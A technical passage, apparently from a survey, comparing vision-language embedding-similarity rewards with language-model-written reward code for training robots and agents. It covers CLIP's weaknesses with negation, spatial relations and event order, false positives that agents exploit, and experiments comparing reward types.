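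It also favours any other visible change. An image with a similarity of only 0.5 to both the goal and the starting image would have a potential of 0.20, higher than the open drawer's. A robot arm blocking the camera might produce such an image.

The full reward adds a bonus near completion:

$$R=r_{\text{base}}+\beta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\Phi_t-\tau)}}\,\bigl(1+\max(0,\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})\bigr).$$

The base reward is either the potential or its change since the last step. The fraction is close to 0 while $\Phi$ is well below the threshold $\tau$ and approaches 1 above it. The agent receives the bonus at every step, so this is not the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. An agent could gain reward by waiting near the goal, like the one that held the drawer at 90%.

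In the drawer example, the bonus would have almost no effect, because with the paper's default values ($\tau=0.7$, $k=10$, $\beta=0.5$), a potential of 0.161 earns a bonus of about 0.002. The defaults probably suit another potential that the paper describes, which compares the goal with a written caption of the scene and has no penalty.

Before training any agents, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the potential rises as a task progresses. They took images at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from six successful runs, two of which involved opening a cabinet drawer. The potential rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive images (72%). It rose at every step in only two runs, but in all six the last image had a higher potential than the first.

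These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Guessing on each of the 18 steps would give at least 13 correct answers about 5% of the time. The first image also gets the full penalty because it is identical to itself, which gives almost any later image an advantage. This could explain the perfect result for first and last images, regardless of the goal text. If it also made the first step of each run correct, the potential was right on only seven of the other 12 steps. Because all the images came from successful runs, the test can't show whether failed runs also score highly.

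Small objects were a particular problem. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the peg was about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP receives. The encoder divides the image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, so the whole peg could fit inside one.

The researchers also tried having a vision-language model describe each image and comparing the description with the goal. The best version got 12 of the 18 steps right, one fewer than CLIP. The model sometimes described progress that hadn't happened, such as a peg "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. In another version, the researchers told the model to list only completed actions and to write "No actions completed" if it was unsure. The model wrote this every time and got no steps right.

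For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues added the CLIP reward to dense rewards that people had written. In the comparison they plot, a four-legged robot had to walk to a target. With the CLIP reward added, it learned faster and more stably, and succeeded more often, than with the hand-written reward alone. This is evidence that CLIP can supplement a good reward, but it doesn't show that CLIP can replace one.

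### Humanoid poses learned from a sentence

The best-known test of CLIP as the only reward is a 2023 experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues with a simulated humanoid. The researchers described each goal in a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", using the first wording they tried. They counted a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least 50 of 100 steps.

| Pose | Success rate |
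|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

For each pose, the table shows the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One of the authors judged the runs. Success on five of the eight poses was striking at the time, since a reward function for the lotus position would take some work to write by hand. Crossed arms and hands on hips probably failed because they look much like ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet.

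The appearance of the simulation made a large difference. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. Similarly, in a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill, agents failed when the simulator drew the hill as a plain line but succeeded when it showed a picture of a mountain. CLIP learned mainly from pictures on the internet, and few of those look like a bare physics simulation.

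The success rates in the table come from plain similarity, but the agents in the car task trained with goal-baseline regularisation. For the humanoid, regularisation made the kneeling reward agree better with human labels, especially with smaller encoders, but the three poses that had failed without it still failed.

The researchers also trained agents to kneel, using four encoders of different sizes. Every run with the largest encoder succeeded, and no run with the other three did.

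### Comparing rewards without training

To see why the change was so abrupt, Rocamonde and colleagues compared the rewards directly, using a measure called EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form $\mathcal{C}(R)$, which cancels out any potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps:

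$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho\bigl(\mathcal{C}(R_1),\mathcal{C}(R_2)\bigr)}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. If both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, putting them in standard form just subtracts each one's average, which doesn't affect the correlation.

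The researchers compared CLIP's reward with human labels, which are 1 for images that show the goal and 0 for the rest. In this case,

$$\rho=\frac{\text{sd}(\text{labels})}{\text{sd}(\text{CLIP reward})}\times\bigl(\text{mean reward of goal images}-\text{mean reward of other images}\bigr),$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Suppose half of the images show the goal, the two means are 0.30 and 0.26, and CLIP's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.03. Then $\rho=(0.5/0.03)\times0.04=0.67$, and the distance is 0.41.

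For kneeling, the distance shrank steadily as the encoder grew, but the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% with the last increase in size. A modest improvement in the reward can determine whether an agent learns a task, and the point at which this happens is hard to predict from the distance.

The paper's claim that the quality of the best policy "depends entirely" on the correlation can't be right in general, because correlation is an average over images and an agent looks for the maximum. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images show the goal and score 0.30. Of the other 500, 499 score 0.20 and one, which shows the humanoid in an odd position, scores 0.35. The correlation is 0.996 and the distance only 0.05. But if the humanoid can reach that odd position and stay there, the best policy under this reward is to do so and never kneel.

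### How training exploits false positives

A false positive is a high reward for behaviour that doesn't meet the goal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied false positives in three games with sparse rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s adventure game; Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; and a Minigrid task, in which an agent carries out a series of instructions on a grid. They gave the agents step-by-step instructions and an extra reward for following them, based on the similarity between the instruction and the agent's behaviour. They had even trained the encoders that measured this similarity further on expert play from the same games.

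In all three games, the agents did worse with the extra reward than without it. In Montezuma's Revenge, they collected rewards across much of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

The researchers identify two weaknesses of cosine similarity. It gives too much weight to shared words, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have similar embeddings although the outcomes differ. It also changes little when steps are missing or out of order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high reward by only picking up the tool. To check for these weaknesses, the researchers reversed recordings, cut them short, swapped the order of two tasks, and put "do not" in front of instructions. The recordings no longer matched the instructions, but the pairs still scored highly.

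Training makes such errors worse because it changes which states the agent visits. An encoder that overrates a few rare images would do well on a fixed set of test images. But once an agent comes across one of these images and receives a high reward, the algorithm makes the behaviour that led there more likely, so the error occurs more often.

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives, which are rewards given without success, do more harm than false negatives, which are successes that earn no reward. They prove that false positives raise an upper limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one, while false negatives leave it unchanged. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish which error does more harm in practice. False positives also did more harm in an experiment with artificial errors, but the comparison was uneven. The experiment removed the reward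 from a percentage of the correct places but added false rewards to the same percentage of the whole map, which affected far more places.

An agent can also exploit the ambiguity of depth in a camera image. Suppose a camera faces the drawer from two metres away, and the robot holds its gripper 30 cm in front of the handle, on the camera's line of sight. In the image, the gripper covers the handle and looks only about 18% larger than it would at the handle. A reward for "the gripper is holding the handle" may be almost as high as for a real grip, so the robot has little reason to move closer.

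People can be fooled this way too. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgments of short videos. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### Proposed remedies

A second camera makes it harder for an agent to fool the reward by lining up its gripper with the handle, since the two would have to line up in both views at once. Cui and colleagues suggest averaging the similarity over several viewpoints. An agent could still exploit the average to some extent, because scores of 0.9 from one camera and 0.3 from the other average to 0.6. Using the lower of the two scores would be stricter, but a single blocked view could then give a real success a low score.

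Huang and colleagues propose making the reward rarer. Their method, BiMI, pays at most once for each instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\hat q$ that they set using examples of correct behaviour. It also subtracts the instruction's recent rate of apparent success:

$$r=\max\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score of instruction $l$ for the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps on which the score exceeded the threshold in the previous round of training. If the score for an instruction such as "climb the ladder" exceeded the threshold on 30% of steps, something is probably wrong, and the reward falls from 1 to 0.7.

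The table gives the scores for Pixl2R, one of the two similarity rewards tested. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the current image. The novelty bonus is a standard method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no language.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
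| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Novelty bonus and similarity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty bonus and similarity with BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI reverses much of the harm in Minigrid and, combined with the novelty bonus, clearly helps in Montezuma's Revenge. But compared with the novelty bonus alone, which is the fair baseline, the language reward adds very little in Minigrid even with BiMI, and agents in Crafter would do much better without the language reward.

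Adeniji and colleagues are more cautious and use such rewards only for pretraining. When they plotted the scores of three vision-language models over expert demonstrations of robot tasks, the scores jumped up and down instead of rising towards the end. Their method, LAMP, first trains a robot on many different instructions, with a weight of 0.1 on the language reward and 0.9 on a novelty bonus. It then continues training on a conventional reward for the actual task, which somebody still has to write. Robots pretrained this way learned new tasks faster than robots without pretraining, and at least as fast as robots pretrained with the novelty bonus alone.

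One of their checks raises doubts about how much the instructions contributed. When the robot was learning to pick up a cup without the novelty bonus, practising with lines from Shakespeare as instructions prepared it about as well as practising with sensible ones. With the bonus, the Shakespeare version did much worse. The meaning of the text apparently mattered only with the bonus, and this result comes from a single task.

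### Whether larger encoders will solve the problem

These problems may arise because the encoders were too weak, and several results support this explanation. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest encoder. Baumli and colleagues compared encoders with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that larger ones made fewer mistakes on recorded behaviour and produced better agents. They also looked for the typical sign of exploitation, a measured reward that keeps rising while the true reward falls, and didn't see it within their training budget. The potential in *Reward-Zero* uses one of the smaller CLIP encoders, so its mixed results are weak evidence of what the best encoders can do.

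The evidence from the humanoid is weaker than it seems, because the comparison of encoder sizes covers only one pose, with two training runs per encoder. The humanoid also failed to learn to cross its arms with rewards from the largest encoder.

An agent can still find the errors that remain when the error rate is lower. Rocamonde and colleagues trained each humanoid for 10 million steps. If an encoder overrated one in 100,000 of the states visited, the agent would encounter about 100 of them, and training would then steer it towards more. Stronger learning algorithms and longer training make this search more thorough. A larger encoder also receives the same camera image, which has only indirect clues to depth, such as shadows and size.

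More recent models still produce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) describes a robot-training system in which Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model that answers in text, is shown 16 frames of each attempt and asked whether it succeeded. Even after further training on this task, the model answered "yes" for too many failed attempts. The researchers therefore count an attempt as successful only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold greatly reduced false positives on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand. The model is small by current standards, at 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more accurate.

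Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to overcome most of the failures they saw. They still advised monitoring the trained agents independently, because a sentence may not contain enough information about what its author wants.

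## What each method can and cannot specify

Better encoders may fix some failures of embedding rewards, but others come from the form of the reward. Reward code also has limits that a better language model cannot remove.

### What each reward can tell apart

Let $v(s)$ be the list of state variables that reward code can read in state $s$. The code computes

$$R_{\text{code}}(s)=f\bigl(v(s)\bigr),$$

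where $f$ can be any program. It can contain thresholds, exceptions and products, and if it stores values between steps, it can also depend on the past. But when two states have the same variables, every program gives them the same reward. If nothing measures the cup, no choice of $f$ can separate an upright cup from a toppled one.

A plain embedding reward has much less freedom. With $\mathbf g$ as the text vector and $\mathbf s$ as the image vector, both of length 1, it is

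$$R_{\text{emb}}(s)=\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf s=\sum_k g_k s_k.$$

The text fixes the weights $g_k$, so the reward is a linear function of the normalised image vector. For two scenes, the difference in reward is

$$R_{\text{emb}}(s_1)-R_{\text{emb}}(s_2)=\mathbf g\cdot(\mathbf s_1-\mathbf s_2)=\lVert\mathbf s_1-\mathbf s_2\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the text vector and the change in the image vector. Since $\cos\theta$ is at most 1, the rewards can't differ by more than the distance between the image vectors, which is $\sqrt{2-2\,\mathbf s_1\cdot\mathbf s_2}$. For two images with a cosine of 0.99, this is 0.14, whatever the sentence. The real difference is usually far smaller, because only the part of the change that points along $\mathbf g$ counts. In 512 dimensions, the size of the vectors in one common version of CLIP, a change in a random direction has about 4%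 of its length along $\mathbf g$. The rewards would then differ by about 0.006.

An embedding reward can therefore fail in two ways. The encoder may give two scenes nearly the same vector, in which case rewording the goal won't help. Or the vectors may differ, but not in the direction of the goal text, in which case rewording the goal might work.

Linearity also limits how the reward can combine facts. Suppose a cabinet's drawer and door collide when both are open, and the user wants exactly one of them open. If opening the drawer adds one fixed vector to the image vector and opening the door adds another, then (leaving aside the rescaling to length 1)

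$$R(\text{both})+R(\text{neither})=R(\text{drawer only})+R(\text{door only}).$$

The two wanted scenes can't both score higher than the two unwanted ones, because the right side would then be larger than the left. In code, the condition is `drawer_open != door_open`.

An encoder could escape this limit if its vectors had a separate component for the combination. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, give a reason why CLIP-like encoders tend to add vectors instead. An image of a car and a ball should match both "a car" and "a ball", and as little else as possible. The best place for its vector is halfway between the vectors for the two objects. A colour, in their analysis, shifts an object's vector slightly towards the vector for the colour word. The vector for a red car with a black ball is then proportional to

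$$(1-\delta)\bigl(\mathbf i_{\text{car}}+\mathbf i_{\text{ball}}\bigr)+p\,\mathbf t_{\text{red}}+q\,\mathbf t_{\text{black}},$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ set the size of the shifts. A black car with a red ball gives exactly the same sum, so no sentence could give the two scenes different rewards.

Kang and colleagues conclude that no space of this kind can represent both the content of images and which attribute belongs to which object. They argue the same for spatial relations and for negation. These conclusions seem too strong. Halfway is the best place for the vector if only content matters, but the paper's formal conditions require only that right captions score higher than wrong ones. Moving the two scenes' vectors slightly apart would still satisfy them. The argument does explain why an encoder trained mostly to recognise content may represent little else. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words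 Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests that CLIP's embeddings contain some of the information about which attribute belongs to which object, since CLIP confuses these pairings when it compares text with images but not within text or images alone.

### The gap between average vectors

Linearity also lets us say how good an embedding reward is on average. A lemma by Rocamonde and colleagues gives the previous section's formula for the correlation $\rho$ between CLIP's reward and human labels (1 for goal images, 0 for the rest).

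If a share $p$ of the images show the goal, the covariance between reward and labels is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' mean rewards. The labels have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the formula. Because the reward is linear, a group's mean reward is also the reward of its mean vector. With $\mathbf m_G$ as the average vector of the goal images and $\mathbf m_N$ as that of the others,

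$$\rho=\frac{\text{sd}(\text{labels})}{\text{sd}(\text{reward})}\;\mathbf g\cdot(\mathbf m_G-\mathbf m_N).$$

The lemma as printed has integrals over the two groups, but its proof shows that they stand for the average within each group.

For a good reward, the difference between the two average vectors must thus point along the text vector and be large compared with the overall spread of the rewards. Some goals make this hard. Suppose that opening a drawer from 0 to 40 cm turns the image vector steadily through 20°, and that clutter and lighting add random variation to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose also that the text vector lines up perfectly with an uncluttered image of the goal, which is a favorable assumption.

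If half the images show a fully open drawer and half a closed one, the mean rewards for the goal "fully open" are 1 for the right images and $\cos 20^\circ=0.94$ for the wrong ones, and the correlation is 0.83. For the goal "half open", if half the images show the drawer at 20 cm and the rest are split equally between closed and fully open, the mean rewards are 1 and $\cos 10^\circ=0.985$, and the correlation drops to 0.36. The wrong images lie on both sides of the right one, so their average is close to it.

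### Seven requests

The table compares the basic versions of both methods, in which the code can read the usual simulator variables and the encoder receives one image at a time.

| Request | Reward code | Embedding reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the drawer 30 cm" | Works | Too coarse | Measure the opening |
| "Put the cup left of the box" | Works | Close to guessing | One prompt per relation, or matching words to parts of the image |
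| "Move the cup, then open the drawer" | Needs memory | Fails | Video encoder, or one prompt per stage |
| "Don't knock over the cup" | Works | Unreliable, may reward the fall | Second prompt that counts against the reward |
| "Sit in the lotus position" | Possible but laborious | Works | Written criteria for the code |
| "Close the drawer gently" | Works if speed or force is measured | Fails | Added sensors, or video for speed |
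| "Wipe the stain off the table" | Fails without a variable for the stain | Possible if the stain is visible | Detector that measures the stain |

### Quantities and spatial relations

For the 30 cm request, code can return `-abs(opening - 0.30)`, which the designer can scale as needed. The embedding reward barely distinguishes openings close to 30 cm, because a cosine is nearly flat around its maximum. In the example where opening the drawer turns the vector through 20°, an opening of 28 cm is 1° away from the goal and lowers the reward by only 0.00015, less than a hundredth of the variation from clutter.

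The text vector may also not line up with the right image. Captions on the internet rarely give measurements, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) lists even counting among CLIP's weaknesses. A photograph of the drawer at 30 cm could replace the text, but the reward would still be flat near the goal. A ruler or a position sensor solves the problem, but the reward then uses a state variable after all.

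Code can also specify spatial relations easily, for example by comparing the coordinates of a cup and a box. Someone has to decide whether "left" means the robot's left or the viewer's, but the code then applies that decision every time.

Encoders do surprisingly badly at this. In 2022, *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* introduced tests of relations, attributes and word order on which several models scored at or below chance. Kang and colleagues later compared six CLIP-type encoders. The best scored 33.2% on the WhatsUp test, where guessing gives 25%. On spatial questions about ordinary photographs, all six scored between 46% and 49%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. SigLIP, which has replaced CLIP in many systems, scored 26.0% on WhatsUp, lower than both versions of CLIP in the comparison.

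Retraining helps to some extent. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 14.4% on relations and 21.9% on word order, on the 2022 tests. But a higher score can have several causes. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) splits long captions into single facts, such as "The sofa is in the living room", and changes one word at a time. It then checks whether a model scores the true version higher, both when the fact stands alone and when the same word is changed in the full caption.

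CLIP scored the true single fact above a false one 69.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and lost about 2% of this accuracy in full captions. The retrained model with the best score on a popular benchmark recognised single facts 72.6% of the time, but its loss in full captions, which require combining facts, rose to nearly 4%.

The study covered 15 models, including SigLIP 2 and several that answer in text, such as Qwen3-VL-8B. The models that answer in text were much better at single facts, and their performance dropped less on full captions. All 15 models got worse at relations as the number of relations in a caption increased, and the same was true of objects and attributes. A designer who wants an embedding reward for several relations should therefore probably write a short prompt for each relation.

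Another repair keeps more of what the encoder computes. Kang and colleagues compare the vector of every word with the vector of every image patch, instead of using one vector per sentence and one per image. A small neural network then turns this grid of similarities into a score. On WhatsUp, this raised the accuracy of one CLIP encoder from 30.5% to 63.7%. The score is not a linear function of a single image vector, so the limits derived above don't apply to it.

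### The order of events

After the robot has moved the cup and opened the drawer, the scene looks the same whichever came first. A reward based on the current state alone can't tell the difference, even with perfect sensors. Code needs a memory:

```python
if cup_on_table and drawer_opening < 0.01:
    memory["cup_moved_first"] = True
if memory["cup_moved_first"] and drawer_opening >= 0.40:
    return 1.0
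return 0.0
```

The program has to clear the memory at the start of every run. The policy should receive the stored value as part of its observation, because otherwise the same observation can earn different rewards for reasons the agent can't detect. The instruction doesn't specify whether a robot that opens the drawer too early can recover, but the code allows it to close the drawer, move the cup and try again.

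A single image doesn't show the order of events, and using several images doesn't always solve this. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) represent a video by averaging the vectors of four frames, which gives the same result when the video runs backwards.

Encoders designed for video can do better, but for some of them, reversing a clip changes its vector only slightly. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent encoder built on a vision-language model, on 990 clips of actions that have an opposite, such as pushing and pulling a cup. The vectors of a clip and its reversed copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

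Both kinds of failure described earlier occur here. The difference between the vectors of a clip and its reversed copy had an average length of only 0.29, and the difference between the vectors of the two descriptions had an average length of 0.67. These two differences were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.089. The product of the three numbers, about 0.017, is roughly the total advantage of the right clip over the wrong one, summed over both descriptions. The reward for pushing would therefore be less than 0.01 higher for a clip of pushing than for the same clip in reverse.

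The encoder ranked the right clip first 89.5% of the time when the collection contained only the original clips, but only 55.5% of the time when it also contained reversed copies. Guessing between each clip and its copy would give about 45%. Further training that pushed the vectors for each clip and its copy apart recovered part of the loss, raising the result to 63.2% without harming ordinary video search.

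Encoders differ a great deal in this respect. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), the cosine between a clip and its reversed copy was about 0.85 for VideoPrism, which learned partly from captions, and about 0.4 for V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting missing parts of videos. These cosines are between vectors for small parts of the clip, so they aren't comparable with the 0.95 above. But V-JEPA 2 learned without text, so a designer would have to specify the task with a demonstration instead of a sentence.

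Text embeddings also have more trouble separating descriptions that differ only in the arrangement of their words than descriptions that use different words, such as "push" and "pull", which get clearly different vectors. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) examined sentences such as "A red square appears after a blue square". The nearest sentence in the embedding space was the one with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order. Of the two versions with "before", the one that means the same as the original was no closer to it than the one that contradicts it.

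A simpler fix is for the designer to write one prompt for each stage, such as "the cup is on the table", and add a few lines of code that record which stages the robot has reached. The encoder then only has to recognise each scene.

### Prohibitions

Code can express a prohibition as a penalty or as a test that ends the run, as in the drawer reward. Encoders have difficulty with prohibitions because the wording of a prohibition includes what shouldn't happen.

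Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. In one part, a model has to pick the right description of an image from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was about something in the image, such as "This image includes a dog", but only 3% of the time when it was about something missing, such as "This image does not include a cat".

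The result is so far below chance because the word "not" hardly changes the text vector. A photograph of a dog is closer to the false statement "This image does not include a dog" than to the true statement "This image does not include a cat", because the false one mentions a dog. An agent with the goal "a table with no cup on it" might get a higher reward for leaving the cup there.

Newer and larger encoders have not solved this. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from SigLIP or from a version of CLIP with about seven times as many parameters in its image encoder. In *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the largest version of SigLIP 2 scored 23.9% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, slightly below chance.

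One cause is that few training captions contain a negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts the share at no more than 0.7%. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of generated captions with negations, its score on the same questions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. But such training can improve one kind of negation and worsen another. According to *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), one earlier method trained CLIP to handle false denials of objects that are in the image, and another trained it to handle true denials of objects that aren't. Each resulting model did worse than the original CLIP on the other's task.

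Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Take two images of a cat that are identical except that the second also contains a dog. If $\alpha>0$ is the strength of the dog in the second image's vector, and $\beta$ is the weight that the text vector for "a cat without a dog" gives to dogs, the first image scores higher by

$$s(\text{cat})-s(\text{cat and dog})=-\alpha\beta.$$

The dog-free image should rank first, so $\beta$ has to be negative. But training moves the text vector towards the images that fit the caption. These contain no dogs, so $\beta$ moves towards 0, where the two images tie. Training can therefore stop dogs from affecting an image's score, but it doesn't make them lower it.

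This covers only the half of CLIP's training that brings matching pairs together. The other half, which pushes wrong captions away from images, could make $\beta$ negative. Kim and colleagues argue that it would mostly teach CLIP a general reaction to the word "without", but their argument relies on a simplified model in which a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. A single vector can also express rejection in principle, because a designer can subtract the vector for "a dog" from the text vector until $\beta$ is below zero.

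Their fix removes the dog from the text vector and subtracts a penalty if a separate score, computed from the image, indicates that a dog is present. With SigLIP 2, this raised the 23.9% to 81.0%. In a harder test, the system had to rank images that contained, for example, a car but no traffic light above images with both. The ranking score, which is 100 for a perfect order, was 61.5 for plain SigLIP 2, 78.6 after removing the forbidden object from the text vector, and 87.1 with the penalty. Under the simplified theory, removal alone would leave the two groups tied, so the theory understates what a corrected text vector can do.

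*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) similarly turns a denial into a positive question. The system scores "no giraffe" low if the image strongly matches "a giraffe". With OpenAI's CLIP, accuracy on the same questions rose from 39.3% to 78.7%, but that version also compares the four answer options with one another, which a reward function with a single goal text can't do. The more relevant figure here is the 70.3% accuracy without this comparison.

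These repairs work for objects that should be absent. "Without knocking over the cup" is different because the cup is there whether or not the instruction is followed, and the instruction forbids something happening to it. Pokhrel and colleagues point out that finding an object doesn't show whether this kind of instruction has been violated. A system that looked for "a cup" would penalise an upright cup as well.

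The designer therefore has to describe the forbidden result in positive terms, for example as "a cup lying on its side", with the vector $\mathbf h$, and use the reward

$$\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf s-w\,\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf s=(\mathbf g-w\mathbf h)\cdot\mathbf s.$$

This avoids the word "not", but it works only if the encoder can tell a fallen cup from a standing one. It also brings back the weight $w$ from the drawer code, so someone must again decide how much the cup matters. Because the reward is still linear, opening the drawer further can make up for a fallen cup. None of these studies of negation trained an agent on the corrected scores, so we don't know how reliable the scores remain when an agent searches for errors in them.

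### Poses, style and manner

Embedding rewards have their clearest advantage with poses that are easy to recognise but hard to define. In the humanoid experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues, a phrase was enough to specify the lotus position or the splits.

A pose such as the lotus position can be defined, because the person who judged the runs needed criteria for it. The humanoid had to sit with both knees on the floor and pointing outwards, and its feet pointing inwards. A program could check this from the positions of the joints. But a body can meet these conditions and still look wrong, for example with its back bent double. The program needs more code to rule out each such case, while an encoder compares the whole picture with the sentence describing the pose.

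Embedding similarity loses this advantage when two poses differ only in a detail, as with the crossed arms that the humanoid never learned. The criterion ruled out hands that only touched, a difference that takes up few pixels. Code could check whether each wrist is close to the opposite elbow. Cui, Liu and colleagues describe the two methods' strengths in much the same way in *GROVE*, a system that combines them. They write that code sets exact limits on joints and speeds but does not capture whether a movement looks natural, which a similarity score can measure.

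A word like "gently" describes both a style and a physical quantity. If the robot slams the drawer and then stands still, the last image may be identical to the one after a careful push. Identical images have identical vectors, so they get the same reward whichever encoder is used. Video shows the speed, but a short impact can fall between frames. *RoboCLIP* keeps 32 of the 128 images in a run. If those frames are evenly spaced, an impact that lasts one time step has a 75% chance of being missed. Even perfect video may not show force, because a robot pressing against a stuck drawer looks the same at 5 newtons as at 50.

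Code can directly limit the drawer's speed or the contact force, if something measures them. The hard part is choosing the limit, because "gently" might mean less than 5 newtons for a cup and less than 50 for a heavy package.

Lee and colleagues also object that similarity scores give different failures the same low number. A robot that never reached the package and one that hit it too hard might both score 0.2, and the designer couldn't tell from the score what to change. Code with separate terms for distance and force would show the difference, but only if somebody has written the right terms, as the thrown package example showed.

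### Objects without a state variable

A coffee stain usually has no state variable. If a real robot has only joint sensors and a tracking system for solid objects, $v(s)$ is the same whether or not the table is clean, so reward code cannot specify a clean table. At best, it can reward a substitute, such as moving the sponge over the place where the stain was at the start, and the robot could collect the full reward for that with a dry sponge.

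If the task is to wipe a stain off a wooden table, an embedding reward could work, because the stain is visible in the camera image and "a clean wooden table" is the sort of phrase that captions contain. However, a small stain may have little effect on the image's embedding. Reward code usually relies on a detector, a separate program that finds the stain in the image and reports its area, so that the code can reward reducing that area to zero. The reward then depends on the detector, and an agent may learn that covering the stain with the sponge earns as much reward as removing it.

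Cameras also miss things that state variables record. An image of a closed drawer is the same whether the glass inside is whole or broken, but a simulator tracks the glass's position and the code can penalise breaking it.

### What the sentence leaves out

Suppose two people each tell a robot to "open the drawer". One has a plastic cup on the cabinet and is in a hurry. The other has an antique cup that looks much the same. A method that receives only the sentence and the scene has no basis for giving the two requests different rewards, and the same reward would be wrong for at least one of them. A better model can guess more accurately what most people want, but it can't determine from these inputs which of the two is speaking.

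Rocamonde and colleagues expect this problem to grow as tasks become more complex, because a single prompt captures less of what the user has in mind. They suggest using a model that can discuss the task with the user. In the example, one question about the cup would be enough.

Without such a question, both methods have to fill the gap. An embedding reward fills it with what the encoder learned in training. Photographs captioned "an open drawer" probably show few broken cups, so breaking the cup may lower the similarity a little. Nobody chose the amount, and the only way to measure it is to score test images.

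In reward code, the language model's guess about what the user wants is written as conditions such as `if cup_tilt > 20` and weights such as `w=0.1`, which the user can read and change. But if the code doesn't mention the cup at all, the user has to notice that a term for it is missing.

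## Experiments that compare the two methods directly

The limits described so far follow from the form of each reward. Measuring how much they matter in practice requires training agents on both kinds of reward in the same environments. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison in four very different environments. Embedding similarity did worst, and reward code did well only under certain conditions. A third option, AI feedback, gave the best results.

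### Four kinds of reward in four environments

The experiments tested reward code, embedding similarity, AI feedback and a direct score. For the direct score, the language model rates each observation from 0 to 5, and the agent receives the rating as its reward. For AI feedback, the model sees two observations and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal, or states no preference.

Comparisons aren't rewards yet, so a neural network learns to give each observation $o$ a number $r(o)$ that reproduces the model's preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for this purpose, turns two such numbers into a probability:

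$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)}+e^{r(o_2)}}.$$

If the network gives a half-open drawer a 2 and a closed one a 1, the formula predicts a 73% chance that the language model picks the half-open drawer. Training widens the gap between the two numbers if the model picks that drawer and narrows it if the model picks neither. The agent then trains on the network's output. The language model only has to answer a limited number of questions, and a few wrong answers do little harm because the network fits all of them together.

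The four environments were:

- MiniWob, a collection of small web-page tasks such as ticking the right boxes, from which the researchers took five hard ones
- Wordle, a word-guessing game
- NetHack, a long dungeon game with randomly generated levels
- MetaWorld, where a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a ball into a goal and sweep an object into a hole

The agents observed MetaWorld through camera images and the other environments through text. They never received the environment's own reward. The researchers averaged every result over ten training runs and used existing learning settings without tuning them.

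AI feedback was the only method that worked in all four environments. The direct score did nearly as well on MiniWob but much worse in NetHack. Embedding similarity performed worst overall. How well reward code worked depended on whether the environment supplied state variables (symbolic features).

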